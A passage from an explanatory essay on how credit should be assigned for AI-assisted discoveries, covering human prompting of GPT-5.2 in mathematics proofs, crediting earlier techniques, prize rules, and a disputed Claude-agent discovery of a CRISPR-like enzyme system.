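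People also contribute before a model starts. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier. Price then gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had an answer that seemed to work. This work isn't mathematics, and Price says he doesn't know enough to verify the final proofs himself, but without it there might have been no proofs. A label such as "non-significant" human involvement can cover a lot of work of this kind.

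Outsiders can't judge even this much for most of OpenAI's October manuscripts, because the company published its prompts for only ten of them. It was more open about ten results it had announced in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that its model found the arguments, that people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model wrote the Lean proofs. An entry could credit each step separately.

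Earlier mathematicians also have a claim to credit. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique of his that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the technique, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also build on each other's techniques, and they don't list a technique's inventor as a co-author of every proof that uses it. The fair practice is to cite the earlier work, as Schmidhuber demanded of the people who popularised backpropagation.

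Some researchers have tried to say exactly how much of their work was their own. Wouter van Doorn, one of the busiest contributors to Bloom's site, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI" because the ideas weren't his, though he makes the proofs simpler and more general. *From Solvers to Research* cites a paper that credits its parts separately, which is more informative than a single label for the whole paper. The cited paper credits the original solution of one problem to Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia and most of the remaining material to exchanges between people and AI.

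Prizes make decisions about credit harder to avoid. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* summarises a BBC interview in which Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that the institute's prize rules predate AI. The institute has not decided who, if anyone, should receive the million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis.

### An enzyme system that may have been found twice

Lists of mathematical discoveries benefit from the fact that anyone can check a proof and most earlier work is in print. Neither advantage applied to a discovery in biology that Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that laboratories have adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown in early October.

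Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that the team had shared this work with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

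Anthropic replied in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. If so, the agents couldn't have learned of the Copenhagen work by either route, and the case may be an ordinary multiple discovery. But the reply doesn't address Mestre's main suspicion. A scientist who knows which databases and enzyme families look promising can greatly narrow a search without seeing anyone's unpublished results.

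If Mestre's account is right, the Copenhagen team found the system first, but Anthropic announced it first. KoishiChan could search the literature for an earlier solution to problem 728, but outsiders could not have searched the Copenhagen team's unpublished files. A register that credits whoever published first would list Anthropic, and its compiler could add a note on the Copenhagen claim. Whether to write "found by Claude" or "found by Anthropic's biologists using Claude" depends on what instructions the agents received.
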